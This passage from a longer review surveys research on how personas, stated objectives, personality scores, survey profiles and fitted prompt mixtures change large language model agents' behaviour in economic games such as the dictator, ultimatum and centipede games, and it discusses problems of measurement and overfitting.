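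The exceptions, DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B, did not follow the fairness sentence in a game where the dictator either takes 200 and leaves the other player 800, or leaves both with nothing. A dictator who cares only about fairness, and takes fairness to mean equality, should choose nothing for both. None of Charness and Rabin's human subjects did so. The models that passed the test therefore gave up 1,000 points between the two players, and nearly anyone would prefer the answer given by the two that failed. The problem is the word "only" in the fairness sentence, because few people who care about fairness would say they care about nothing else.

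Horton and colleagues built their more human-like samples by finding the mixture of the three personas that best matched the human choices in these six games. The best mixture for GPT-4o was 53% self-interested agents, 37% agents told to maximize the total and 10% fairness agents. The best mixtures for the other three models contained no fairness agents.

They then tried the mixtures on two-stage games, in which the first player either accepts a given allocation or lets the second player choose between two others. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 for agents without personas to 0.094 for the mixtures. This is an improvement, but the mixtures still typically missed by about 31 percentage points, compared with 43 for agents without personas.

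### Characters and personality scores

A character sketch can also greatly change how an agent plays. For *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) wrote 15 short role texts in five groups. The competitive group included a "ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain", and the altruistic group included a "selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others". The three control texts were "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and an empty text.

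Phelps and Russell ran these roles on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 in a one-shot dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent faced a program that always defected, one that always cooperated, or one of two tit-for-tat programs that differed only in their first move. For each role text, they drew 30 random combinations of features that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters, the labels on the options, the other player's pronoun and which option came first. A quirk of formatting is therefore unlikely to have produced the main results.

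| Role group | Share given as dictator | Rounds of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The altruists gave away nearly half of the money even though, under the rules, each agent's goal was to earn money for itself. So a role can outweigh a conflicting instruction elsewhere in the prompt, at least with these models.

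The repeated game is harder to interpret. Phelps and Russell expected the selfish agents to cooperate as little as possible, but they cooperated in two rounds out of five. On the two older versions of GPT-3.5, they cooperated more with partners who cooperated. This may be sensible for a selfish agent, because mutual cooperation gave each player 5 a round and mutual defection 3, and the agent couldn't know which program it faced. On the newest version, the partner's behavior made no clear difference to how much they cooperated. The altruistic agents cooperated at least three quarters of the time on the newest version, whatever the partner did, but on the older ones they cooperated less with defectors. The same altruistic prompts therefore had different effects on releases of GPT-3.5 from the same year.

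Personality scores could give finer control over how selfish an agent is. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) used the Dark Factor of Personality (D-Factor), psychologists' summary of what selfish and exploitative traits have in common. The prompt defined the D-Factor, gave the agent a level from 1 to 5 and added a short description. At level 1, the agent rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain. At level 5, it ruthlessly pursues its own interests and may even enjoy other people's suffering.

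Seventeen fairly small open models then played an ultimatum game over 40 euros, in which proposers could offer either 20 euros or 8. The experiment used 1,000 agents for each level and role at each of two randomness settings. Ferraz and colleagues compared the results with those of 4,166 people who had played the same game and taken a D-Factor questionnaire.

The prompts worked on proposers, whose share of fair offers fell from 91% at level 1 to 77% at level 2, 42% at level 3 and 17% at level 5. Among human proposers, sorted into five bins by their scores, the share fell from 90% to 34%. It fell for all 17 models, but for some it barely changed, and one small model made fair offers only 2% of the time across all levels.

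Many of the models responded less gradually to the levels than the averages suggest. Twelve of the 17 were selfish more than 99% of the time at the top two levels. In a smaller run of 200 decisions per role, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always offered the fair split at levels 1 and 2 and always made the selfish offer at levels 3, 4 and 5, even though level 3 describes someone who balances their own interests against other people's. With only two possible offers, a model that always makes the same choice in the same situation cannot express that balance.

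### Descriptions that don't settle the move

Responders in the same experiment hardly followed the scores. They accepted 8 euros out of 40 in 69% of cases at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5. The level explained 37% of the variation in proposers' choices but only 4% of the variation in responders'. Yet the agents' written justifications changed as they should, with the share containing the word "fairness" falling from 89% to 9% across the levels.

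Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed what responders said but not what motivated them, because personality had little influence on an explicit choice between 8 euros and nothing. I think a simpler explanation fits the prompts better: the descriptions don't tell a responder what to do.

A level 1 agent rarely harms others and puts fairness first, but these aims conflict here because rejecting the offer upholds fairness by taking 32 euros from the proposer. A level 5 agent has reason to accept, because 8 euros is better than nothing, but also to reject, because it enjoys seeing the other player suffer. Such descriptions should produce, roughly, acceptance rates that peak at the middle levels.

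A second set of prompts supports this reading. Ferraz and colleagues replaced the general descriptions with role-specific ones for five of the models. The new prompts described the fair responder as compelled to answer greedy behavior even at a cost, and told the ruthless one that taking 8 euros is "objectively better" than taking none. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. Because these prompts nearly dictate the answer, this is better evidence that the models follow instructions than that they act on a motive. The prompts also moved every model's acceptance rates further from the human ones.

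The comparison with human responders is shaky because the paper contradicts itself. According to its introduction, people with high D-Factor scores accept unfair offers more readily, but its statistics show them rejecting more.

"Aggressive" is a similarly incomplete instruction. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked GPT-4o for complete strategies instead of single moves in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*. The model wrote an aggressive, cooperative or neutral plan in plain language for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, then turned the plan into a program. A user can therefore inspect and test a strategy before relying on it. Willis and colleagues collected 25 strategies for each attitude under each of three prompt styles and ran tournaments among them.

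With the plain prompt, an aggressive strategy scored 2.09 points a round against a cooperative one, which scored 1.55. The aggressive strategy won the match, but two cooperative strategies playing each other scored 3.00 each. Someone who wants points is therefore better off asking for aggression only against an aggressive opponent, where an aggressive strategy scored 1.81, compared with 1.55 for a cooperative one.

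Even that advantage depended on the prompt. In the second style, GPT-4o criticized its own draft and rewrote it, which made the aggressive strategies more cooperative. Against them, cooperative strategies now earned 2.53 and aggressive ones 2.20. In the third style, the model first planned for a story with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and cooperation was again the better reply to aggression (2.08 against 1.65). The prompt style therefore changed a user's reasons for choosing aggression or cooperation, even though the requested attitudes stayed the same. Neutral strategies did about as well as cooperative ones throughout, which Willis and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o leans towards cooperation without being asked.

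### Identities without motives

A demographic identity doesn't tell the agent what motive to have. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) ran 10,000 dictator games on each of ten models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Each agent received a random age, sex, education, income, occupation and other traits, plus one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The other player might be a friend, a stranger or a stranger whom the agent would meet afterwards, and in some games the dictator could take money as well as give it. Ma checked whether each factor changed giving in the direction found in studies of people.

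The models mostly did not reproduce human patterns of giving. Older people tend to give more, and no model reproduced this. Four of the ten models reproduced women's greater generosity, and one reproduced the greater generosity of married people. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on 10 of 14 factors and GPT-4o on only 2. The best possible score was 12, because human studies don't agree on a direction for two of the factors. Effects also reversed between models, with higher-income agents giving more on some Llama and Gemma models and less on the larger Qwen model.

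The situation had a more consistent effect than the identity. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger the agent would meet later, and seven gave less when taking was allowed. The two weakest models add little evidence to any of these counts, since fewer than 8% of their answers had the arithmetic right.

Ma concludes that a human-like identity doesn't produce human-like behavior. This conclusion is fair but limited, because the test is demanding. Being 45 and married is not a reason to give away 30 dollars, and even among people such traits only shift averages. Training against stereotypes may partly explain why sex and marriage didn't affect GPT-4o's choices, as Ma acknowledges, and for many uses this lack of effect would be welcome. Horton and colleagues similarly argue that such simulations require the model to represent how a trait interacts with a strategic setting, and that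 otherwise it may produce a caricature.

Labels can also change meaning between languages. In another experiment by Horton and colleagues, GPT-4 rated the fairness of raising the price of snow shovels after a storm, with personas ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". In English, liberal agents rated the increases 0.73 points less fair than moderate agents did, on a four-point scale. When they translated the prompts into ten other languages, liberal agents rated the increases 0.12 points fairer than moderates did. Horton and colleagues suggest that political labels mean different things outside the English-speaking world. The meaning of an instruction to care only about one's own payoff probably changes less in translation, although they didn't test that.

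### The rest of the prompt

Even a prompt with no stated motive can affect how much an agent gives. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to measure this in the dictator game, with eight models from eight developers.

1. They chose eight system prompts. One was empty, three were very short (such as "You are a helpful assistant"), and four were long prompts attributed to real products: DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They removed details such as the current date.
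2. They wrote ten neutral versions of the game's instructions by hand. They didn't let a model write them, because they doubted that its rewordings would stay neutral.
3. Each model answered each version ten times under each system prompt, which gives up to 100 answers per combination. The sum stayed at 10 dollars. In separate runs they kept "You are a helpful assistant" and varied the amount or the unit instead.
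4. The model answered freely, and then the same model reduced its answer to a fixed format recording how much it kept, how much it gave or whether it refused. Einwiller and colleagues discarded refusals and invalid answers.

They also counted words in the free answers that express how committed the speaker is to a claim, such as "definitely" or "I think", and words that connect or justify claims, such as "because" and "therefore". The word lists came from existing collections of annotated text.

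Most models split the money equally most of the time, whatever the system prompt. The short prompts made little difference, except on Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models noticeably more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, and Grok's prompt also made those two noticeably more generous. Claude's prompt had little effect on any model. The paper lists Llama both among the models that became more generous and among those that didn't change. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split under every prompt. Gemini's choices varied a good deal, even between neutral rewordings.

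The word counts are less informative. DeepSeek used more connecting words, and a wider range of them, when it defended an equal split. Einwiller and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper reasoning, but a model can write "because" without reasoning deeply. The D-Factor responders' vocabulary changed while their choices mostly stayed the same, which is a good reason not to infer motives from wording.

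The experiment is limited because each model judged its own answers, and because the paper describes effects as significant but presents its main results as plots, without statistical tests. None of the system prompts told the agent to be fair or selfish, so the experiment can't show whether a long product prompt would weaken such an instruction. It does show that the "no persona" default varies with the system prompt, so a company that adds "care only about the user's payoff" to a long product prompt starts from a different default than a researcher who adds it to an empty one.

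### What a single prompt can prove

Many studies run one prompt a hundred times and report a narrow margin of error. The repeats measure only how much the model's answers vary under that exact wording, so the margin doesn't include how much they would change if the prompt were paraphrased.

Suppose the average gift differs between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and individual answers to one wording vary with a standard deviation of 20. With k wordings and n answers to each, the standard error of the overall average is

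√(10²/k + 20²/(kn))

With these invented numbers, a researcher who runs one wording 100 times would report a standard error of 2 points, because the data reflect only the second term, but the true standard error is 10.2. Using ten wordings with ten answers each lowers it to 3.7 with the same number of calls to the model. In general, repeating one wording does not reduce the first term.

The effect of wording matters most for small differences and for claims about default behavior. If one model gives 45% and another 50%, the wording of one sentence could easily explain the difference. Wording matters less for the gap between 3% and 44% in Phelps and Russell's dictator games, which rests on several role texts and many formats. Horton and colleagues used only one sentence per objective, but those sentences pushed four models close to the extremes in six games, which an accident of wording is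 unlikely to do. Ferraz and colleagues used one description per personality level, and rewriting the descriptions reversed the responder result. Their first set of prompts therefore could not have supported a general claim that personality has no effect on responders.

Another risk is that researchers try many prompts and publish only the one that works. Horton and colleagues call this prompt hacking, by analogy with searching data for a significant result. They recommend publishing all the code and reporting results for many variations of a prompt, which is cheap when a rerun costs a few dollars.

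### When people write the instructions

Outside the laboratory, the person an agent acts for usually writes its prompt. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents that then negotiated for them, and compared the outcomes with negotiations between people in the same setting. Although the agents were built on the same model, their outcomes varied at least as much as those between people. When the researchers matched agents with different counterparts, the results still varied with who had written the instructions, and the writer often mattered more than the information or code that the agents shared.

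In a study of bargaining over cars, some participants were better than others at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted. The study's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls this skill "machine fluency" and reports that the prompt writers' individual characteristics predict it. Notes from a talk on the study describe poor prompts as ones that set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, and good prompts as rich sets of instructions. A price limit tells the agent which deals to refuse but not which of the acceptable deals to prefer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the agent's payoff objective, then compares the agent's bargaining with what theory recommends. This measures the agent's skill separately from its user's.

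An experiment with real goods seems to suggest the opposite. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which ran for a week in December 2025, Claude models interviewed the company's employees about what they wanted to trade and then bargained for them. In the run that counted, 69 agents closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In two of the four parallel runs, some people had a weaker model as their agent, which affected prices. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that instructions to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices.

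According to a blog post by dgallitelli, aggressive sellers received 6.04 dollars more per item, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), but they had also set asking prices 26 dollars higher before the bargaining began. After adjusting for this, the difference was 0.95 dollars (p = 0.275). The post concludes that prompting is a placebo here. That conclusion is too strong, because people chose their own instructions, the sample was small, and the instructions were about how to bargain. Every agent already had a goal from the interview. Project Deal therefore doesn't contradict Imas, Lee and Misra, whose participants had to tell their agents what to aim for as well as how to bargain.

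### Objectives against identities

Giving the agent an objective appears to be more dependable than giving it an identity, but no experiment described here compares the two directly. The closest comparison is GPT-4o, which followed nearly all of Horton and colleagues' objectives and showed almost none of the human patterns that Ma looked for. However, Horton and colleagues tested whether the agent obeyed, while Ma tested whether it resembled people. The D-Factor experiment is more useful because the models and the game stayed the same while the description became more explicit, and the responders' choices then followed the description.

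Phelps and Russell's characters are the best evidence on the other side, since they shifted dictators' choices about as far as one could hope. But many of the character descriptions include an objective. The trader "prioritizes personal gain", and the text for one of the selfish roles mentions maximizing personal benefit. These results therefore don't show how much the occupation contributed. A better test would pair both a trader and a philanthropist with each of Horton and colleagues' three objectives and check whether the occupation still made a difference.

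Whether an objective works also depends on its wording and on the model's ability to follow it. "Fairness" has to mean something definite, and the word "only" has to be intended. Phelps and Russell note that the oldest GPT-3 models in Horton's early experiments did not follow the same three sentences that later models followed.

Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models behind this evidence. The role experiments used GPT-3.5 from 2023, and the experiments on objectives, identities and whole strategies mostly used models from 2024. The most recent model in any of the persona experiments is GPT-5.1, which Ferraz and colleagues tested in a small extra run. It switched completely between fair and selfish offers as a proposer when the description changed, but it accepted every offer at every level as a responder, so a newer model is not necessarily easier to steer in every role.

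## Giving the agent numbers, examples and human data

A prompt that calls an agent "selfish" doesn't specify how selfish it should be. Even a numbered scale may not help much. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 played exactly the same way at the middle level of the D-Factor scale as at the top level. Several research groups have therefore tried to replace the adjective with measured data, such as a real person's past choices, numbers fitted to a group's behavior, or survey scores. Most of these groups want to simulate people, so they judge a prompt by how closely the agents' play matches human play.

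### Past choices as a persona

Saponara and colleagues used people's answers to the Slider Measure, the six allocation questions used to calculate the SVO angle, as personas for the centipede game. In their version, the pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player whose turn it is can either pass or take. Taking ends the game and gives that player 75% of the pot and the other player 25%.

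| Turn | Who decides | A gets if they take | B gets if they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

If B passes at turn 6, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" game and 140 points each in the "fair-end" game. A selfish B takes 180 at turn 6 in both games, because passing would give B at most 140. A selfish A who foresees this takes 150 at turn 5 rather than end up with 60, and the same reasoning at each earlier turn leads A to take 30 at the start.

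Turn 6 of the fair-end game is the best place to check whether B cares about A's points, because B gives up 40 points by passing and A gains 80. If B values each of A's points at w of its own, it passes when w is above one half, which corresponds to an SVO angle of about 27°. In the zero-end game, passing at turn 6 leaves both players with nothing, so even a kind player should take.

The system prompt has two versions. The "blinded" version tells the model that it is a participant and should choose what it prefers. The "unblinded" version tells it that it is an expert at predicting human decisions and asks what a participant would prefer. Experimenters usually hide a study's purpose from human participants so it doesn't influence their choices. But a model that lacks this context may fill it in differently in each condition, which could distort the comparison between conditions.

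To add a persona, Saponara and colleagues listed the six slider questions with all nine options for each, and marked the options that one real participant had chosen. The prompt also gave the person's SVO angle and the matching category, and told the model to act accordingly. The unblinded version instead told the model that the participant would act that way. Because the prompt always combined examples of behavior, a number and an adjective, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

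The human sample contained 56 different sets of answers. For each one, Saponara and colleagues recorded the model's probability of taking at each turn, and then averaged over the sample:

P(take at turn n) = Σ f(c) · P(take at turn n | profile c)

Here f(c) is the share of people who gave the set of answers c. The error is the average gap between this probability and the human one across the six turns. Adding the profiles reduced the error by 36% on average in the fair-end game, where the eight models' mean error fell from 0.46 to 0.28, and by 25% in the zero-end game, where it fell from 0.32 to 0.24.

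These improvements are real, but they began from a poor starting point. In the zero-end game, an agent that flipped a coin at every turn matched people better than every model given profiles except Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models beat the coin.

The coin does well partly because its error can never exceed 0.5, while a model that always makes the same move can be off by 1. If 60% of people take at some turn, the coin is off by 0.1 and a model that always takes is off by 0.4. Models that almost always make the same move at a given turn therefore do badly on this measure, even if their moves are sensible. The coin also plays both games identically, though people don't, so it can't predict how people's play changes when the ending changes.

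The profiles did move play in the right direction. In curves fitted to all eight models together, agents with an SVO angle of 8° took at turn 3 of the fair-end game about 70% of the time, compared with 35% for agents with an angle of 37°. Both angles were common in the human sample. At turn 6, the figures were 54% and 33%. A player who strictly weighted payoffs by these angles would always take at 8° and always pass at 37°, so the agents followed the profiles only loosely, at least on average. In the zero-end game, more prosocial agents took slightly more often at turn 6, as they should.

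A close match doesn't show that the model understood the game. With profiles, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest error of any model in the fair-end game, at about 0.1. But when Saponara and colleagues gave it the comprehension test from the human experiment, it almost always failed the question about what B receives if A takes at turn 3.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the Slider Measure to the models themselves, without any profile. The scores changed with the order of the options and the version of the prompt. GPT-5.4 switched from self-interested to prosocial when it had to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. On average, the models' scores had no detectable relationship to how they played the centipede game by default. A model can apparently act on a profile in its prompt without having a stable profile of its own.

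### Fitting a prompt to a group

A researcher can also search for prompts that together reproduce the choices of a whole group. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, describe two ways to do this. Their selection method starts with a list of candidate prompts and looks for the best mixture:

minimize d(P, Σ w_θ P̂_θ) over the weights w_θ, with Σ w_θ = 1 and every w_θ ≥ 0

P is the distribution of human choices, P̂_θ is the distribution the model produces with prompt θ, w_θ is the share of agents that receive this prompt, and d measures the distance between two distributions. For example, suppose 60% of dictators give half and 40% give nothing. If one prompt always makes the model give half and another always makes it give nothing, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the human data perfectly. Horton and colleagues fitted mixtures of equity, efficiency and selfish agents to dictator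 games in this way. Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*, also varied prompts to reproduce the range of human behavior in classic economic games.

The construction method keeps the wording fixed and tunes numbers inside it. A template might leave a blank for the weight on the agent's own payoff and another for its dislike of inequality. If φ stands for the numbers in the blanks, the task is to

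minimize d(P, P̂_θ(φ)) over φ

The researcher tries some values, measures the distance, and lets a search algorithm propose better ones.

Manning and Horton used the construction method on the Charness-Rabin dictator games. Their template scored the agent from 1 to 10 on its concern for the total payoff, its self-interest and its aversion to inequality. (The template printed in the paper leaves out the sentence about self-interest, although the text lists it as one of the three numbers.) They fitted groups of three agents, all running on GPT-4o, to human choices in six games at once. After trying 20 groups, they kept this one:

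| Agent | Total payoff | Self-interest | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Only the third agent, a selfish player, is a recognizable type. The first is supposed to put the highest priority on both its own payoff and equality, and the second cares little about anything. The numbers are probably better understood as settings that make GPT-4o give the right mixture of answers than as estimates of what people want. Twenty groups are also a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so very different numbers might fit equally well.

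The next table shows how far the agents' choices were from people's. Each error is the average gap between the share of agents and the share of people who chose a given option. The coin-flip column isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the human choices the paper reports for the two-stage games.

| Games | GPT-4o without persona | Tuned agents | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 | – |
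| 20 two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 20 two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 | – |

Without further fitting, the tuned agents came closer to people's choices than plain GPT-4o did in 31 of the 40 decisions in the two-stage games, which Horton and colleagues also used to test their mixtures. For first players, replacing GPT-4o's extreme choices with coin flips would produce most of the large gain. The result for second players is more convincing because the tuned agents came much closer to people's choices than coin flips would.

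Manning and Horton then wrote eight three-player games with payoffs that, as far as they knew, no published experiment had used. In one, the player who decides can take $1 and give the other two 75 cents each, or take 50 cents and give them $1 each. Manning and Horton registered the design and the agents' settings in advance and recruited 494 people online. The tuned agents' error was about 21% lower than plain GPT-4o's, and they did at least as well as the alternatives in five of the eight games. People split fairly evenly in most of these games, so a 50/50 guess might have been hard to outperform here too.

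The improvement depended on what the three adjustable numbers described. Manning and Horton ran the same search with a template about the agent's fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, its passion for taxidermy and its ability to swim. No combination of these numbers brought GPT-4o closer to people in the six dictator games than it was with no persona.

### Prompts that fit only one game

Manning and Horton use an invented example to explain the main danger of fitting prompts. Suppose people in a 20-dollar dictator game offer between 6 and 9 dollars, while a model with no persona offers 3 or 4. A researcher could match the human offers by telling the model "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9". Telling it "You are self-interested but fair" might happen to produce the same offers.

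The usual safeguard against overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of one set of data, is to tune on half of the data and test on the other half. It fails here because both halves consist of offers between 6 and 9, so both prompts pass. But in a 5-dollar game, where people might offer 1 or 2 dollars, following the first prompt would mean offering more than the whole sum. The second prompt can at least adapt to the new amount, because it describes a motive that could also produce sensible choices in another game rather than the results of one game.

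Manning and Horton choose candidate prompts based on a theory of why people behave as they do in the games. They then tune the prompts on one game and validate them on a different one that should involve the same motives. If the tuned prompts beat the plain model in both games, that gives some reason to trust them in a third game for which no human data exist. Tuning on several games at once also helps avoid prompts that fit only one game, because a rule such as "offer between 6 and 9" rarely fits all of them.

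A bad prompt may still pass if the validation game is too similar to the first game. A reworded 20-dollar dictator game, for instance, wouldn't expose the random-number prompt. If the games are too different, a useful prompt may fail because the second game brings in other motives. A researcher still has to judge which games belong together, as Manning and Horton acknowledge.

Manning and Horton show overfitting in a game about strategic reasoning. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Manning and Horton fitted a mixture of ten agents, each told to always pick one particular number. The mixture matched the human choices perfectly, but it did worse than GPT-4o with no persona on two variants with different payoffs, because the agents kept picking the same numbers. A mixture of agents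 told how many steps ahead to think fitted the original game less closely but beat GPT-4o with no persona on both variants.

The same thinking-ahead agents later predicted people's choices in about 1,500 new games, drawn at random from a set of 883,320. On average, they gave people's choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did, and 1.22 times the probability that uniform guessing would. This is good evidence for the method, but it concerns how people reason about opponents, not how they trade their own payoff against fairness.

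### A thousand survey profiles

In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) took data on 1,000 Americans from a paid survey that had measured 21 traits, including altruism, trust, risk aversion, willingness to punish and dislike of having less than others. They gave each of 1,000 agents one person's scores, along with that person's age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test, and did not fit the prompts to the game at all.

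The prompt explains that each trait has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then lists the scores to as many as 17 decimal places. It tells the agent to play the ultimatum game "as someone of this personality", with 100 coins worth 10 cents each, but doesn't tell it to maximize its earnings. Kitadai and colleagues ran the game with no persona, with all 21 traits, and with six traits chosen to represent the main patterns in the survey.

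Without personas, GPT-4o's offers centered on 40 coins, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's most common offer was 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered almost exclusively 40. As responders, all three accepted nearly any offer above 20, whereas people's acceptance rate rises gradually with the offer. The next table gives the distance between the agents' choices and those of people in earlier classroom experiments. It measures how much one distribution would have to shift to become the other, so a lower number means a closer match.

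| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

The best personas reduced the distance by 58% to 69% for responders but only 14% to 33% for proposers. In the D-Factor experiment, by contrast, proposers followed their scores and responders hardly did. The content of the profiles probably explains the difference. Scores for punishment and inequality aversion bear directly on whether to reject a low offer, while a general selfishness score does not determine that choice. A proposer also has to guess what the responder will accept, and Kitadai and colleagues suggest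 that fixed traits help little with this.

More information didn't always help. Gemini matched people better with six traits than with 21, perhaps because with 21 it applied each score too literally and rejected too many offers.

The traits and the human choices came from different groups of people, so the experiment can't show whether an agent given one person's scores plays as that person would. Part of the gain may also come just from giving every agent a different prompt. Kitadai and colleagues had turned off the randomness in the models' answers, which left agents without personas little reason to differ. Assigning the scores at random, or replacing them with irrelevant ones as in the taxidermy test, would show how much the actual traits contributed.

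### Choosing which facts to include

The more detailed a profile is, the more the model has to pick out which facts matter, and it may pick the wrong ones. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested which facts about a person are worth including. Its largest body of data came from repeated public goods games that varied in group size, length, returns and whether players could talk, reward or punish.

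Na and colleagues first drew up 30 features from earlier research, such as a tendency to make promises or to reward others. One language model read the records of 3,691 participants and scored each feature from 0 to 10 wherever the record gave evidence for it. A second model then played the games with different parts of these profiles in its prompt. The researchers picked the feature that brought the results closest to human ones and added others as long as they helped. They then tested the chosen features on 250 games with new participants and new combinations of rules.

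Their score compares the agents' distance from people, D, with two benchmarks:

S = 100 · (D_reference − D) / (D_reference − D_human)

D_reference is the distance for an uninformed guess, and D_human is the expected distance between two samples of people. An uninformed guess scores 0, and a second human sample scores about 100. A negative score means a result worse than guessing.

In the new public goods games, agents without a profile scored −1.0. Agents given only one feature, how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free-ride or otherwise behave badly, scored 65.5. Adding all the other features with evidence gave 62.5, which isn't clearly different. The best of three general-purpose persona collections, built from survey answers, scored 18.6.

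The winning feature describes one side of reciprocity. It specifies what the agent should do when others stop cooperating, which a word like "generous" leaves open. Some accurate descriptions of a person, including how readily they rewarded others, made the simulation worse than giving the agent no profile. The description of promise-making caused the largest error during the selection stage.

Na and colleagues found similar patterns in two other kinds of game. In three-way bargaining over chips, agents given one feature scored 77.5, those given all 20 features scored 53.1 and those given no profile scored 40.5. In games based on the 11-to-20 request game, the best single feature was sensitivity to payoffs. Agents given that feature scored 73.5, compared with 12.2 for those given no profile.

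When they gave agents in the public goods games this payoff-sensitivity profile, however, the score dropped to −68.0, far below the score for agents with no profile. This may be because a single request for money reveals little about how someone behaves in a group. Validation on new versions of the same game would not have revealed the problem, because the profile passed that test easily.

The score of 73.5 comes from pooling the requests in all games with the same bonus rule. When Na and colleagues compared agents with people in each individual game, agents without a profile did better. Agents with a profile had matched how often people made each request overall, but had often made the requests in the wrong games. To predict the effect of a particular rule change, a researcher needs agents that match people in individual games. The best features also changed with the model, so a list of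 useful facts for one model may not suit another.

### Worked examples

An example of a fair or selfish move could make an instruction more specific, but there is little direct evidence on how such examples affect play. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that almost none included illustrative examples. Examples in such experiments usually explain the rules rather than show how a fair person would play.

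*Reward Design with Language Models* by Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), an early study of prompting with examples, used GPT-3 as a judge instead of a player. GPT-3 trained a separate program to act as the responder in the ultimatum game. The prompt showed GPT-3 some offers and responses, and whether an imaginary user approved of each response. GPT-3 then judged the program's responses in the same way, and the program adjusted its play to get more approvals. The users had definite standards, such as rejecting anything below 30% or below 60% of the money, or anything other than an equal split, but the prompt never stated these standards outright.

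With ten examples, GPT-3 judged new offers about as well as a small conventional model trained on the same examples. With only one example, it also needed a short explanation of why the response was right or wrong. Kwon and colleagues found that leaving out the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by 31.67% on average and the trained program's accuracy by 28.8%.

One example isn't enough to show the agent what the user wants. A user who approves of rejecting an offer of 20 coins out of 100 may want at least 30, at least 60 or exactly 50. More examples narrow the range, but even with ten offers spread at random between 0 and 100, the highest rejected offer and the lowest accepted one will typically be about 18 coins apart, and the user's limit could be anywhere between them. Stating the user's reason in a sentence can remove this uncertainty right away.

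Examples could also cause the kind of overfitting that Manning and Horton warn about. An agent that sees a generous dictator give 5 dollars out of 10 might learn to give half or to give 5 dollars. Researchers would have to test it with a different sum to find out which it learned.

The SVO profiles that Saponara and colleagues used are the closest thing to a modern test of demonstrations, since the agent sees six real choices and then makes a decision in another game. Running the same prompts with only the choices, only the angle and only the category would be enough to separate the effect of the examples.

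## How the game is described

Every agent needs the rules of the game in its prompt, and the wording of those rules can change how much it shares even when nobody has told it what to care about. Renaming an option or changing the story doesn't change the payoffs, and multiplying every payoff by ten changes the numbers but not the incentives. A player who weighs only payoffs should ignore all of these changes. So should an inequity-averse player, because multiplying the payoffs by ten also multiplies every term in the Fehr-Schmidt formula by ten. A responder with α = 0.5 wants at least 25% of the money whether the sum is $10 or $10,000.

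### The size of the stakes

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose how to divide $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The prompts were a few sentences long and gave no motive. In separate prompts, the models named the smallest share they would accept.

| Model | Average offer | Change per tenfold rise in stakes (points) | Average minimum accepted |
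|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −5.1 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | 10.0% |
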